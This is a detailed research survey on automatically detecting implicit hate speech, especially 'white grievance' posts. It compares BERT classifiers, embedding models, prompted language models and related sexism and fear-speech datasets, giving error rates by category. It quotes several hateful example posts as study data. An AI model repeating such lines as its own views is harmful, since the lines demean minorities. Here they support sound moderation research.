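HateBERT is BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, and DeBERTa is a later, similar model. Every model did much better on explicit posts. In AbuseEval, BERT correctly labelled only about seven of the 72 implicit posts on average. That figure is very unstable, because implicit recall varied across five training runs by about nine percentage points either way, almost as much as the average itself.

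Caselli and colleagues also tried a cruder division of the original offensive posts, counting any post with a profanity or slur as explicit and the rest as implicit. BERT's recall was then 67.1% for explicit posts and 22.5% for implicit ones, a gap about as large as with their other division.

These recall figures make implicit posts look harder to detect as hate than they are. The models had to choose between explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless, so an implicit post labelled as explicit hate counts as an error, even though a moderator would still have received an alert. Ocampo and colleagues found that their best model confused implicit posts with both explicit hate and harmless posts. When they compared each kind of hate separately with harmless posts, they got an F1 of 85.0 for explicit hate and 67.0 for implicit hate.

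This second comparison has a different weakness, because F1 depends on how common a class is. If a detector caught 85% of both kinds of hate and wrongly flagged 5% of the 2,681 harmless test posts, its F1 would be about 88 for explicit hate (1,501 posts) and 66 for implicit hate (186 posts). The reported gap could therefore appear even if a detector caught both equally well.

Rarity also affects what a model learns. Ocampo and colleagues created 23,957 extra implicit training posts by swapping words, translating posts into Russian and back, and generating new text with GPT-2. This raised the implicit share of the training set from 4% to 56%, and HateBERT's implicit recall rose from 38.2% to 55.9%, so a lack of examples evidently caused part of its original difficulty. The remaining gap of 27 points may reflect the indirect wording, but it may also reflect the limited variety of the added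 posts, which were all derived from 866 originals.

In *Focal Inferential Infusion*, the baseline BERT model did better on whichever kind of hate, explicit or implicit, was more common in each of three datasets. Its F1 was 50.3 on explicit posts and 23.3 on implicit posts in AbuseEval, and 37.8 and 8.9 in the Gab Hate Corpus. On *Latent Hatred*, where implicit hate was more common, it scored 26.8 on explicit hate and 55.8 on implicit hate.

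Explicit hate is probably easier to detect, since a slur is strong evidence that requires little interpretation. But none of these experiments separates the effect of indirect language from the effect of having too few implicit examples. Augmented BERT, by contrast, caught about 70% of grievance posts after training on a dataset with many examples of implicit hate, which suggests that training matters. It also only had to decide between hate and not hate.

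### Adding background knowledge

Grievance posts depend on knowledge that they don't state, so ElSherief and colleagues tried supplying it from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and ideas, and ConceptNet, a network of everyday associations between words. They searched each post for names and phrases that matched an entry, such as "white people" or "antifa". They took the list of numbers that represents each matching entry, averaged the lists if there were several, and attached the result to BERT's representation of the post. A small neural network used the combination to choose a label.

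Adding Wikidata or ConceptNet lowered F1 in both tasks. In the two-way task, F1 fell from 70.4 to 69.9 with Wikidata and to 69.3 with ConceptNet. In the six-way task, macro F1 fell from 58.6 to about 54 with either source, and F1 for grievance fell from 66.6 to 65.8 with Wikidata and to 66.2 with ConceptNet.

Wikidata had a match for only about half of the posts, which was part of the problem. ConceptNet matched nearly all of them, so low coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Knowing what "white people" means does little to reveal the accusation in the Black Lives Matter post. ElSherief and colleagues suggest that detectors need to reason about how the entities in a post relate to one another.

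A language model can write background for each post instead of looking up its words. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) asked an uncensored version of Llama 2 for up to 150 words of neutral context on each post. When they combined this context with BERTweet, a BERT-type model trained on tweets, macro F1 on *Latent Hatred* rose from 77.1 to 77.3.

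They also added the output of an emotion classifier, and the best of several ways to combine all three sources reached 77.8. The simplest way, joining them end to end, would be a poor choice for a moderator worried about missed grievance posts, because it raised the miss rate from 18% to 38% while reducing the false-positive rate from 21% to 10%.

### Pulling posts towards their implied meaning

*Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* presents FiADD, a training method that uses the implied statements annotators wrote for *Latent Hatred*. A model represents each post as a point in a space with many dimensions, where posts it treats as similar lie close together. During training, FiADD moves an implicit post closer to statements of what such posts imply and further from posts with other labels. The Black Lives Matter post, for instance,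 should move towards statements such as "Black activists are racist towards white people".

The method first divides the posts under each label into three clusters. It then gives every implicit post a score, which in simplified form is:

score = (closeness to its own cluster + closeness to the matching cluster of implied statements) / (total closeness to nearby clusters with other labels)

Closeness falls exponentially with squared distance. The training procedure penalises low scores through this formula:

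penalty = −(1 − score)^γ × log(score)

The first factor puts extra weight on posts near the boundary with another label, and a larger γ strengthens that emphasis. FiADD gives this penalty and the ordinary classification error equal weight. The implied statements are available only during training, so at test time the model receives only the post.

With BERT and three labels, F1 for implicit hate in *Latent Hatred* rose from 55.8 to 57.6, but F1 for posts that are not hateful fell from 77.2 to 74.7, and overall macro F1 rose by only 0.09 points. The published comparison uses the best of three training runs. In the other two, F1 for implicit hate changed by −0.7 and +0.3 points, so a gain of nearly two points is not typical. On AbuseEval, where the researchers wrote the implied statements themselves, the full method lowered F1 for implicit hate from 23.3 to 20.9.

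FiADD moved implicit posts closer to their implied statements, as intended. On a scale where zero means that the two groups overlap, their separation fell from 0.13 after ordinary training to 0.01 with FiADD. Despite this shift, detection barely improved. Moving hateful posts towards their implied meanings is not enough to improve detection if harmless posts with similar wording move with them.

### Larger embedding models

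The clearest progress came from replacing BERT with newer, larger models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and recent ones build on large language models. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned four of them, with between 560 million and seven billion parameters (the weights adjusted during training), compared with about 110 million in the standard version of BERT. They added a small classifier to each model and trained the two together to label posts as hate or not hate. As in the 2021 experiment, they excluded explicit hate.

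Jasper, a model with two billion parameters, did best on *Latent Hatred*, with a macro F1 of 81.68 against 80.58 for the best earlier system. Three general language models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned in the same way, scored between 77.0 and 78.4, so size alone did not produce the improvement.

Macro F1 also averages in the easier not-hateful class, so these scores look much higher than the 70.4 that ElSherief and colleagues reported. A closer comparison uses F1 for the hateful class, along with the two kinds of error:

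| Model | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented BERT (2021) | 26.8% | about 20% | 70.4 |
| BERTweet (2025) | 18.3% | 21.4% | 69.6 |
| NV-Embed (2025) | 20.5% | 14.3% | 74.0 |
| Jasper (2025) | 26.4% | 10.3% | 73.9 |

The comparison with 2021 is approximate because Cheremetiev and colleagues used 5,460 implicit posts rather than the full set. Jasper missed about the same share of hateful posts as augmented BERT but wrongly marked about half as many harmless posts as hate. NV-Embed, the largest of the four, did better on both measures. BERTweet had the lowest miss rate in the table, but it marked more than a fifth of harmless posts as hate.

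The gains were much larger when a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. After training on *Latent Hatred*, NV-Embed reached a macro F1 of 84.84 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. That was 20.35 points higher than the best earlier system. NV-Embed's gains were about nine points on *Social Bias Frames* and on DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool a classifier. These results suggest that the newer models learn something less specific to one dataset. They provide little evidence about grievance posts, however, because ToxiGen consists of statements about minorities rather than complaints on behalf of a majority.

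Transfer to *Latent Hatred* is more relevant to a detector that has never seen its grievance posts. E5, the smallest of the four models, had a macro F1 of 79.6 on *Latent Hatred* after training on it, but 58.7 after training on *Social Bias Frames*. Moderators should therefore expect more errors from a detector trained on other material than from one trained and tested on *Latent Hatred*.

Some of the apparent errors may also be labelling mistakes in the dataset. Cheremetiev and colleagues looked at posts that their models mislabelled with high confidence. One post labelled "not hate" mocks supporters of diversity as wanting to "keep brainwahsing whites to accept their destruction". Another blames an unnamed group for a "white-guilt concept" that is supposedly ravaging Western societies. Both fit the definition of white grievance, and the models marked both as hate. The researchers suspect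 that some such posts were labelled wrongly. If so, the false-positive rate includes grievance posts that the models classified correctly.

The missed posts that the researchers describe often required political background to recognise as hate. NV-Embed, for example, missed a post claiming that the "alt-right" was being "proven right about nationalism". Grouping its errors by topic showed that it tended to mark harmless posts about immigration or Jewish people as hate, but more often missed hateful posts about the American right and alt-right.

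Neither FiADD's published results nor the main results of the embedding study separate white grievance from other implicit hate, so it is unclear whether the newer classifiers miss fewer grievance posts than BERT did or improved only on other categories. A prompted language model, which does have results by category, missed grievance posts less often than posts in any other sizeable category.

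## Do prompted language models recognise grievance posts better?

In the one test that breaks results down by category, a prompted language model missed 13.6% of white grievance posts, a lower rate than for any other kind of implicit hate. But it marked 39% of harmless posts as hate, and a BERT classifier separated hateful from harmless posts much better overall. These results come from one master's thesis on a small model from 2024, and it is unclear whether today's much larger models would show the same pattern across categories.

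### How the test worked

*What's in a phrase?* (Im, 2025) compared BERT with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba released in June 2024. The test set contained 4,126 posts from *Latent Hatred*, of which 1,250 were implicit hate, 218 explicit hate and 2,658 not hate. Im left out implicit posts with no category.

Im tried seven prompts and analysed the categories only for the one with the highest macro F1. That prompt began with 24 labelled posts that Im had picked by hand as clear examples, eight each of explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. It then told the model to choose one of those three labels. For implicit hate, it asked the model to consider whether the post was "white grievance" or one of the other five categories, which the prompt named but did not define. The prompt repeated the three permitted answers at the end, because in trial runs the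 model tended to stop following instructions near the beginning.

The thesis prints one of the eight examples for each label, and all three mention white people. The implicit example is "sure! whatever whitey!", the explicit one is about "white trash power", and the harmless one claims that white people founded South Africa. The first two insult white people rather than complain on their behalf. A shorter prompt, with one example per label, used a real grievance post as its explicit example, which compared white South Africans to frogs in boiling water as "anti-white racial violence escalates". If that post was also among the 24 examples in the longer prompt, the model had been given an example of such a complaint labelled as hateful.

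### Misses and false positives

The rows below show the dataset's labels and the columns show Qwen's answers:

| Dataset label | Implicit hate | Explicit hate | Not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 538 | 412 | 300 | 1,250 |
| Explicit hate | 69 | 141 | 8 | 218 |
| Not hate | 758 | 288 | 1,612 | 2,658 |

Qwen often confused explicit and implicit hate, but either label would alert a moderator. If either label counts as a detection, Qwen missed 8 of the 218 explicit posts (3.7%) and 300 of the 1,250 implicit posts (24.0%). It wrongly flagged 758 + 288 = 1,046 of the 2,658 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 39.4%.

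Compared with most results for trained classifiers, the gap between 3.7% and 24.0% is better evidence that explicit hate is easier to detect than implicit hate. Those classifiers were usually trained on far more explicit posts than implicit ones, or the reverse, whereas Qwen was given eight of each. The gap is also striking because the explicit posts in this dataset contain few ordinary slurs.

Overall, Qwen missed 308 of 1,468 hateful posts (21.0%). Im trained one version of BERT on the detailed categories, merged its predictions back into the three main labels and tested it on the same posts. Its published precision and recall imply that it missed more hateful posts than Qwen, about 456 (31%), but wrongly flagged only about 294 harmless ones (11%). Of the posts BERT marked as hate, 77% were labelled hate in the dataset, compared with 53% for Qwen.

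Qwen's lower miss rate does not make it a better detector than BERT. Flagging a random 32% of the posts that BERT had passed would cut BERT's misses to about 310 and raise its false positives to about 1,050. Qwen had 308 misses and 1,046 false positives, so on these totals it did no better than BERT with random flagging added.

This comparison slightly favours BERT. It was trained on 12,474 posts labelled by the same annotators, so it could learn their labelling habits, such as not flagging posts that point out racism. Qwen was given only 24 examples. Some of Qwen's false positives may also be hateful grievance posts that the crowd workers mislabelled as harmless. But Qwen had about 750 more false positives than BERT, and mislabelled posts are unlikely to explain most of them.

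False positives would be a bigger problem on an ordinary platform, where hate is rarer. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Qwen would catch 79 of them but also flag about 3,900 harmless posts, so only about one in 50 flagged posts would be hateful. In practice the false-positive rate would probably be lower, because the harmless posts in *Latent Hatred* come from accounts around hate groups and contain keywords typical of those groups.

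### Grievance compared with other implicit hate

The next table compares Qwen's miss rates with those of augmented BERT, the best classifier in ElSherief and colleagues' original experiments. The last column repeats how much of each category the team added when it enlarged the dataset.

| Category | Posts in Qwen's test | Qwen miss rate | Augmented BERT miss rate | Added posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
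| White grievance | 301 | 13.6% | 29.6% | 5% |
| Stereotypes | 223 | 16.3% | 23.3% | 9% |
| Incitement | 252 | 21.4% | 36.3% | 7% |
| Threatening | 130 | 33.8% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Irony | 156 | 35.9% | 9.3% | 83% |
| Inferiority | 172 | 36.7% | 12.3% | 72% |

(Another 16 posts belong to the category "other", of which Qwen missed 18.8%.)

Qwen missed about 41 of the 301 grievance posts. The margin of error for a sample this size is about four percentage points, so the difference from stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The difference from incitement is probably real, and the differences from the last three categories are far too large to be due to chance.

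Qwen missed a smaller share of grievance posts than of irony or threats, a difference the overall miss rate does not show. If Qwen had flagged posts at random, it would have missed about the same share of every category, so something about grievance posts makes Qwen more likely to flag them.

Qwen may be responding to the topic rather than the accusation, and so flagging most posts about the treatment of white people, including harmless ones. Ruling this out would require the false-positive rate for harmless posts on that topic, but Im reports false positives only for the whole test set. If the rate for that topic were close to 86%, the share of grievance posts that Qwen caught, the model would not be distinguishing hateful posts on the topic from harmless ones.

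It is also unclear whether Qwen is better than BERT at detecting grievance. Augmented BERT had a false-positive rate of about 20%. Flagging enough extra posts at random to raise that to Qwen's 39% would cut the share of grievance posts it misses from 29.6% to about 22%, which is still higher than Qwen's 13.6%. But BERT gives each post a score, so a developer could instead lower the score needed for a hate label. That should catch more hate than random flagging for the same number of false positives, and it might close the gap.

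Im ranks the categories by how often Qwen gave the exact answer "implicit hate". Grievance comes first on this measure too, at 56.5%, and threats come last, at 9.2%. But Qwen labelled another 56.9% of threats as explicit hate, so it labelled most of them as hateful. One of the threats it labelled explicit was "round them up send them home. asap." Im questions whether such posts belong in a dataset of implicit hate. The doubt is reasonable, since Ocampo and colleagues relabelled about half of their sample as explicit.

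Im also read 100 of the grievance posts, about a third for each of Qwen's answers. The answers seemed to follow the tone of the posts. Of the 34 posts Qwen marked as explicit hate, 23 were alarmist, such as a warning that "the white race is being slowly exterminated". Of the 33 it marked as implicit hate, 20 were ironic, mocking or frustrated. One writer opposed non-white immigration "because far too many hate whites". Of the 33 it missed, 24 were restrained.

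Some of the misses are debatable. In one, the writer says she is white and happy and asks whether that makes her a racist and a supremacist. She may be mocking people who call white pride racist, but she accuses nobody directly. In another, the writer says white people should donate to "pro-white groups", which is closer to incitement than to a complaint of mistreatment. If the annotators were wrong about posts like these, Qwen's real miss rate on grievance is lower than 13.6%.

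### Why the ranking reverses

BERT missed many grievance posts and few threats, while Qwen did the opposite. This reversal is not specific to grievance, because it also appears when the six categories are split into two groups of three. Across the three categories that ElSherief and colleagues enlarged by adding posts, BERT missed about 9% and Qwen 36%. Across grievance, incitement and stereotypes, which contain few added posts, BERT missed about 30% and Qwen 17%.

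The order within the first group hardly changes between the models. Both missed incitement most often, and although grievance and stereotypes swap places, the gap between them is small in each case. The results therefore give little reason to think that grievance in particular is hard for BERT and easy for Qwen, since the same contrast appears for incitement.

The added posts probably explain BERT's side of the reversal, since BERT trained on many of them and may have learned their style. Qwen was not trained on them and judged each post from the prompt and its general knowledge of language.

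Some of the posts that Qwen missed would also look mild to most readers. The missed inferiority posts include "She's a girl, of course she has mood swings", and the missed irony posts include a joke about which pronoun to use for people "transitioning into martians". The first reads more like a post from *Social Bias Frames* than a tweet from a white nationalist's timeline, although the thesis does not trace posts to their sources. Among the threats, Qwen missed a demand to cut federal funds to sanctuary cities and arrest their mayors, which could pass for an ordinary, if harsh, political opinion.

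Im suggests another explanation for Qwen's low miss rate on grievance, which is that these posts use vocabulary typical of white supremacists. Both explanations could contribute, since ElSherief and colleagues selected the original posts by keyword. The prompt may also have helped, because "white grievance" names a subject, whereas "irony" and "inferiority" could apply to a post about anything.

A weakness with humour may also contribute, as Im argues, but it cannot be the only cause, because many of the grievance posts that Qwen caught were ironic or mocking. Comparing original and added posts within each category would separate these explanations better, but neither Im nor ElSherief and colleagues published that comparison.

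### What changing the prompt does

Im ran all seven prompts on the same test set, and the published counts show each prompt's trade-off between misses and false positives. The last column below is the share of hateful posts the model caught minus the false-positive rate. A detector that flagged posts at random would score about 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

| Prompt or model | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Difference |
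|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels only | 4.1% | 73.1% | 23 |
| Labels and definitions | 2.3% | 76.3% | 21 |
| One example per label | 9.2% | 57.7% | 33 |
| Eight examples per label | 27.2% | 33.7% | 39 |
| Eight examples and category names | 21.0% | 39.4% | 40 |
| Nine labels, six-plus-one categories grouped as implicit hate | 1.0% | 85.1% | 14 |
| Nine labels, ungrouped | 0.1% | 98.3% | 2 |
| BERT, same posts | 31% | 11% | 58 |

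The last prompt shows that a low miss rate can mean little when a model flags almost everything. It offered "white grievance", the other categories, "explicit hate" and "not hate" as nine possible answers. Qwen missed only two of the 1,468 hateful posts, so it must have caught nearly every grievance post, but it also flagged 2,614 of the 2,658 harmless posts. Eight of the nine answers were kinds of hate, so a model choosing at random would have flagged about 89% of posts.

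Adding examples to the prompt helped most. The share of harmless posts that Qwen flagged fell from nearly three quarters with no examples to a third with eight per label, although it also missed many more hateful posts. The examples included harmless posts that mention race, which may have taught the model that such posts can be acceptable.

Adding the category names to those examples made Qwen flag more posts, but it became hardly better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. It caught 92 more hateful posts overall and flagged 149 more harmless ones. Both rates rose by about six percentage points, so the difference between them barely changed. Im found a larger improvement, with macro F1 rising from 43.4 to 46.1, because that score also measures how well the model distinguishes implicit hate from explicit hate.

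Definitions had a similar effect. Im reports that they improved the detection of implicit hate, and F1 for that label rose from 17.0 to 23.0. But the model still marked 933 of the 1,250 implicit posts as explicit, and its false-positive rate rose by three points. This is partly because the prompt defined explicit hate as "any communication that disparages a person or a group" on the basis of race or another characteristic, which also covers indirect attacks.

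A definition that exempts attacks on ideas, like one in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, could have the opposite effect. Im's experiment covers only one pair of definitions and one model, and it gives results by category only for the best prompt.

### Larger models

Qwen2-7B is small and dated, and larger models may hold more information about the politics behind a grievance post. *SMARTER* tested several larger models on *Latent Hatred* in 2025, including GPT-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The models labelled posts as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate, and separately sorted implicit posts into the six categories. Each model did both tasks without examples and then with 16 examples per label.

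The table gives macro F1. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, learned from the full training set rather than from a prompt.

| Model | Three labels, no examples | Three labels, 16 each | Six categories, no examples | Six categories, 16 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 25 | 42 | 15 |
| Qwen-32B | 47 | 57 | 49 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63 | 57 | 38 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51 | 60 | 58 | 40 |
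| ModernBERT, trained | 61 | – | 64 | – |

On the three-label task, the best prompted models were about level with ModernBERT, but they were further behind on the six categories. These scores aren't directly comparable with Im's, because *SMARTER* sampled its test posts by label rather than keeping the dataset's natural mix of labels.

None of these results gives a miss rate for grievance posts. The three-label scores combine all implicit hate, and the six-category task has no "not hate" option, so a model must assign a category of hate even to a grievance post it would otherwise have judged harmless. GPT-5-chat's score of 58 shows moderate agreement with the research assistants about types of hate, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have flagged the posts as hate.

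One advantage of the six-category task over Im's test is that it uses the 4,153 posts from before the expansion, so the added posts cannot affect it. A good test of whether Qwen's ranking holds for stronger models would be to mix those 4,153 posts with harmless ones and report misses by category.

Adding examples to the prompt helped three of the four models on the three-label task but lowered every model's score on the six categories. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Across three random selections, GPT-5-chat scored between 29 and 51 on the six categories. The dataset's inconsistent category labels may be part of the reason, because contradictory examples give the model no clear rule to follow.

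*SMARTER* is a method for training smaller models on limited data. A model first learns from a collection of offensive posts with written explanations, then from a small number of posts from the target dataset. For each of these target posts, it writes one explanation for the correct label and others for the wrong labels. Further training makes it more likely to produce the explanation for the correct label and less likely to produce the others. With up to 256 posts per label, Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 60 on the six categories, up from 32 before any of this training. That is slightly higher than GPT-5-chat, but this required labelling more than half as many posts as the full training set contains.

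The explanations can sound convincing without describing the post. In one post, the writer asks for "a couple of grammes" of what is evidently white power. A version of T5, the other model in the study, generated an explanation that the post expressed frustration over minorities' perceived privilege and cast the majority as the real victims of racism. This is almost exactly the dataset's definition of white grievance, but the post mentions neither privilege nor victims. The model then output the label incitement, which is also the dataset's label for the post.

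*SMARTER* used GPT-4o-mini to check whether explanations supported the chosen label. On the six categories, GPT-4o-mini approved 99.6% of the explanations from this version of T5 when it was trained on its own explanations. But the check did not include the original post, so an explanation could describe a grievance that isn't in the post and still pass. A moderator should therefore not treat a fluent explanation about white victimhood as proof that the post expresses that grievance.

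### Using a language model for background

A language model can also explain a post's background and leave the decision to a trained classifier. Brook and Markov compared this approach with direct detection, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, for both. As the detector, Gemini saw only the post and the possible labels. To supply background, it described the people, events and rhetorical devices in the post, along with any implied meaning. The background prompt did not mention hate speech, so that the description would not reveal the answer.

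In the most successful version of the classifier, the researchers converted the post and the background into numbers separately and joined the two lists. They averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Macro F1, hate or not hate | F1, hateful class | Macro F1, six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini decides | 70 | 65 | 26 |
| Trained classifier, post only | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| Trained classifier with Gemini's background | 75 | 69 | 53 |

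Gemini was nearly as good as the basic classifier at separating hateful from harmless posts, but much worse at naming the category. It was given the category names without definitions, and a name such as "white grievance" is hard to apply consistently without an explanation of where it ends and incitement begins. Without examples, the commercial models in *SMARTER* scored between 42 and 58 on the six categories. The two studies used different models and test posts, so the lack of definitions is only a plausible reason for the gap.

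Adding background from Gemini raised the classifier's macro F1 by three points on the hate task and two on the category task. When ElSherief and colleagues added information from Wikidata and ConceptNet to BERT, its scores fell. Gemini's background probably worked better because it was based on the whole post rather than on matches to separate names and phrases.

The score also depended on how the background was added. When Gemini rewrote the post to include it, macro F1 on the hate task fell to 71, slightly below the score for the post alone. The rewriting may have removed wording that the classifier needed. The background notes were also long, averaging 78 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 17 for a post, so they could easily outweigh the original text.

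### Counting grievance posts

Researchers also use language models to measure how common a type of post is, for example to see whether white grievance appears more often in posts that mention immigration. For this purpose, a model's errors matter most when they affect one group of posts more than another.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion, using 18 models on 37 labelling tasks, including the six categories of *Latent Hatred*. For each task, the researchers split the texts into two groups, often by whether they contained a keyword. They tested whether a label was more common in one group, first with human labels and then with a model's. The model's labels could produce a difference that the human labels did not show, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

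Averaged over all tasks, GPT-4o led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. The average gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. High agreement with human labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 of 93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

The study also found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation that its statistical model could explain. This doesn't necessarily contradict Im, whose prompts moved the false-positive rate from 34% to 98%, because the two studies measured different things. *Large Language Model Hacking* counted wrong statistical conclusions and compared prompts after adjusting for how accurate each one was. If a better prompt works by making the labels more accurate, most of its benefit is therefore attributed to accuracy rather than to the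 prompt, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their results also show that a researcher could keep changing the model and prompt until they got the finding they wanted, such as a rise in grievance in a particular community. In 94% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

Using human labels alone was the safest protection against false findings. With only 100 labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, although such a small sample can easily miss a real difference. For grievance posts, a hand-labelled sample should include harmless posts on the same topic. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a community that often discusses white people for one that often portrays them as victims.

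## What do datasets on sexism, fear speech and political victimhood show?

Several datasets besides *Latent Hatred* contain posts that present a dominant group as the victim, but none of those discussed here has a separate score for detecting such posts. Two datasets on sexism put these posts in the same category as attacks on feminism. A collection of fear speech from India mixes them with warnings about Muslims, and an existing hate speech detector did little better than chance on the collection. Two other studies examine claims of victimhood in American political speeches and Polish online comments, but they don't measure how well software detects hate.

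### Men as victims

EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) is a yearly competition that began in 2021. Teams build systems that find sexist posts in English and Spanish and sort them into five categories, including "ideological and inequality". *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues, 2025) defines this category as posts that discredit the feminist movement, deny inequality between men and women, or "present men as victims of gender-based oppression". The last part closely resembles the *Latent Hatred* definition of white grievance, with men in place of white people and sexism in place of racism.

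The 2025 data contain about 10,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter, each labelled by six people. The competition uses the word "sexist" broadly. According to ODESIA's *Sexism classification*, a task page on a benchmarking site hosted by the Spanish university UNED, a post counts if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One Spanish post in the 2025 data says only that there is a large gender gap in the writer's province, and it is labelled "reported" sexism. The category labels for such posts are not shown, but "ideological and inequality" seems the most likely one. If so, the category includes complaints on behalf of women as well as men.

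The available scores average over all five categories. *Overview de EXIST 2021* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams submitted 61 runs for the category task in 2021. The winner had an F1 of 57.9, compared with 78.0 for deciding whether a post was sexist at all, according to the participant davidguzmanr in *EXIST-2021*. ODESIA's *EXIST 2022* lists a best score of 58.5 for English posts from the 2022 edition, achieved by RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT.

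Later results use a measure called ICM, which isn't comparable with F1. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual version of the same model, has an ICM of 0.40 on the page for ODESIA's *exist 2023 sexism categorization*. For 2025, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues report a normalised ICM, where a perfect system scores 1. The best of their three systems scored 0.54 on the categories, and their best score for deciding whether a post was sexist was 0.78.

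A score for "ideological and inequality" alone would be more informative, but it wouldn't isolate the victim claims either. If they are a small part of the category, a detector could miss most of them and still score well. Someone would have to relabel the posts within the category to find out whether this happens.

One of the 2025 systems shows how a detector's design can end up omitting victim claims. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues gave a language model the category definitions and asked it for adjectives that would help distinguish the categories. Adding adjectives for the other two tasks brought the list to 132. A second language model then rated how well each adjective described a post, and a small classifier used those ratings to choose the labels.

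The list of adjectives contains "victimizing" and "victim-blaming", which describe what a post does to someone else. It has no word such as "aggrieved" or "resentful" for a writer who claims to be the victim, although the definition mentions male victims. The system scored 0.48 on the categories with the adjectives alone and 0.54 when the researchers added XLM-RoBERTa's representation of the post, which may capture some of what the adjectives leave out.

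Ruiz (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Transformer-Based Models for Sexism Detection in Text*, tested three models on the EXIST tasks and found that all of them tended to label too many posts as sexist. In the more complex tasks, they used the "not sexist" label too rarely. Qwen made this error to a greater degree with Im's nine-label prompt.

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected 764 statements from psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes. Of these, 536 are sexist and 228 are not. They derived four categories of sexist content from a smaller set of these questionnaires. One category, "denying inequality and rejection of feminism", covers both claims that men and women are already equal and opposition to feminism.

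One example in the definition implies that men lose out to women, although the definition doesn't mention men as victims. The example is the claim that many women "seek special favors, such as hiring policies that favor them over men", while pretending to ask for equality. This claim has nearly every part of a grievance claim: a group to blame, an undeserved privilege and an appeal to fairness. The example tweet for the same category is very different, because it calls feminism a "poison of victimhood", which accuses women of playing the victim but doesn't present men as victims.

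The two schemes also classify nearly the same sentence differently. EXIST illustrates "ideological and inequality" with a post saying that "the whole equality thing is getting out of hand". Samory and colleagues use a longer version of that sentence to illustrate "endorsements of inequality", their category for posts that accept and justify inequality. Even if both projects published scores by category, the scores would not measure the same thing.

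Five crowd workers labelled each text, and a text counted as sexist if at least three of them thought it was. The majority recognised 743 of the 764 sexist questionnaire statements as sexist, but the workers found it harder to name the type of sexism. In a trial with 91 sexist statements, they agreed with the researchers on only about half of those in the category for denying inequality, often choosing "stereotypes and comparisons" instead. The *Latent Hatred* annotators sometimes had similar trouble telling grievances from stereotypes.

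The project also shows that the wording around a claim can affect how people judge it. Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but" and deleted the phrase before showing the tweets to workers. A pilot study had found that people who saw the phrase tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist. Without it, the workers still judged 773 of 1,280 tweets to be sexist. They agreed less often with the sexist labels in an older dataset of hostile sexism, doing so for 278 of 678 tweets.

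The classifiers only had to decide whether a text was sexist. BERT did best overall, but its macro F1 on the questionnaire statements was 63 after training on a mixture of sources. Even a classifier trained on other questionnaire statements reached only 72, while scores on the older tweets exceeded 90. The statements are polite, complete sentences, and people had little trouble with them, so these scores are decent evidence that classifiers struggle with sexism in civil language. Google's Perspective API, which also did poorly on *Latent Hatred*, had the lowest scores on all the social media datasets.

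The trial is weaker evidence about victim claims, because only 15 of its 91 statements were in the category for denying inequality, and not all of those 15 are complaints about women's privileges. When Samory and colleagues analysed BERT's errors, endorsements of inequality stood out as the difficult category.

They also asked workers to make sexist texts non-sexist with as few changes as possible. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually as smart as men". A simple word-based classifier scored about 90 on the older tweets, but less than 70 when these edited texts replaced the ordinary harmless ones. Including some edited texts in training helped. Grievance research lacks a comparable test that pairs each hateful complaint with a harmless near-copy.

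### Majorities that claim to be in danger

Fear speech portrays a group as a threat to make an audience afraid of it. Like many grievance posts, it presents the audience's own group as under attack, but it may only warn of future harm, without the complaint of unfair treatment found in a grievance post.

*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) studied messages about Muslims in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. The researchers collected the messages between August 2018 and August 2019 and used a list of Muslim-related words to select which ones to label. Hindus make up 79% of India's population and Muslims 13%, so messages that present Hindus as endangered portray a large majority as victims of a minority.

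The paper's guidelines list several ways to create fear, including references to past events, misinterpreted verses from the Quran and speculation that Muslims will dominate. Their example of such speculation is messages about Muslims occupying top government positions and exploiting Hindus. This is a grievance claim because it has a victim, a culprit and an unfair advantage. The fear speech label also covers warnings of a takeover that don't complain of mistreatment. For example, the paper prints as typical fear speech a message saying that three Indian states are about to become Islamic.

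Two PhD students trained seven undergraduates to apply the guidelines, and three annotators labelled each message. They agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 for the types of hate in *Latent Hatred*. Saha and colleagues point out that some related hate speech tasks have had even lower agreement.

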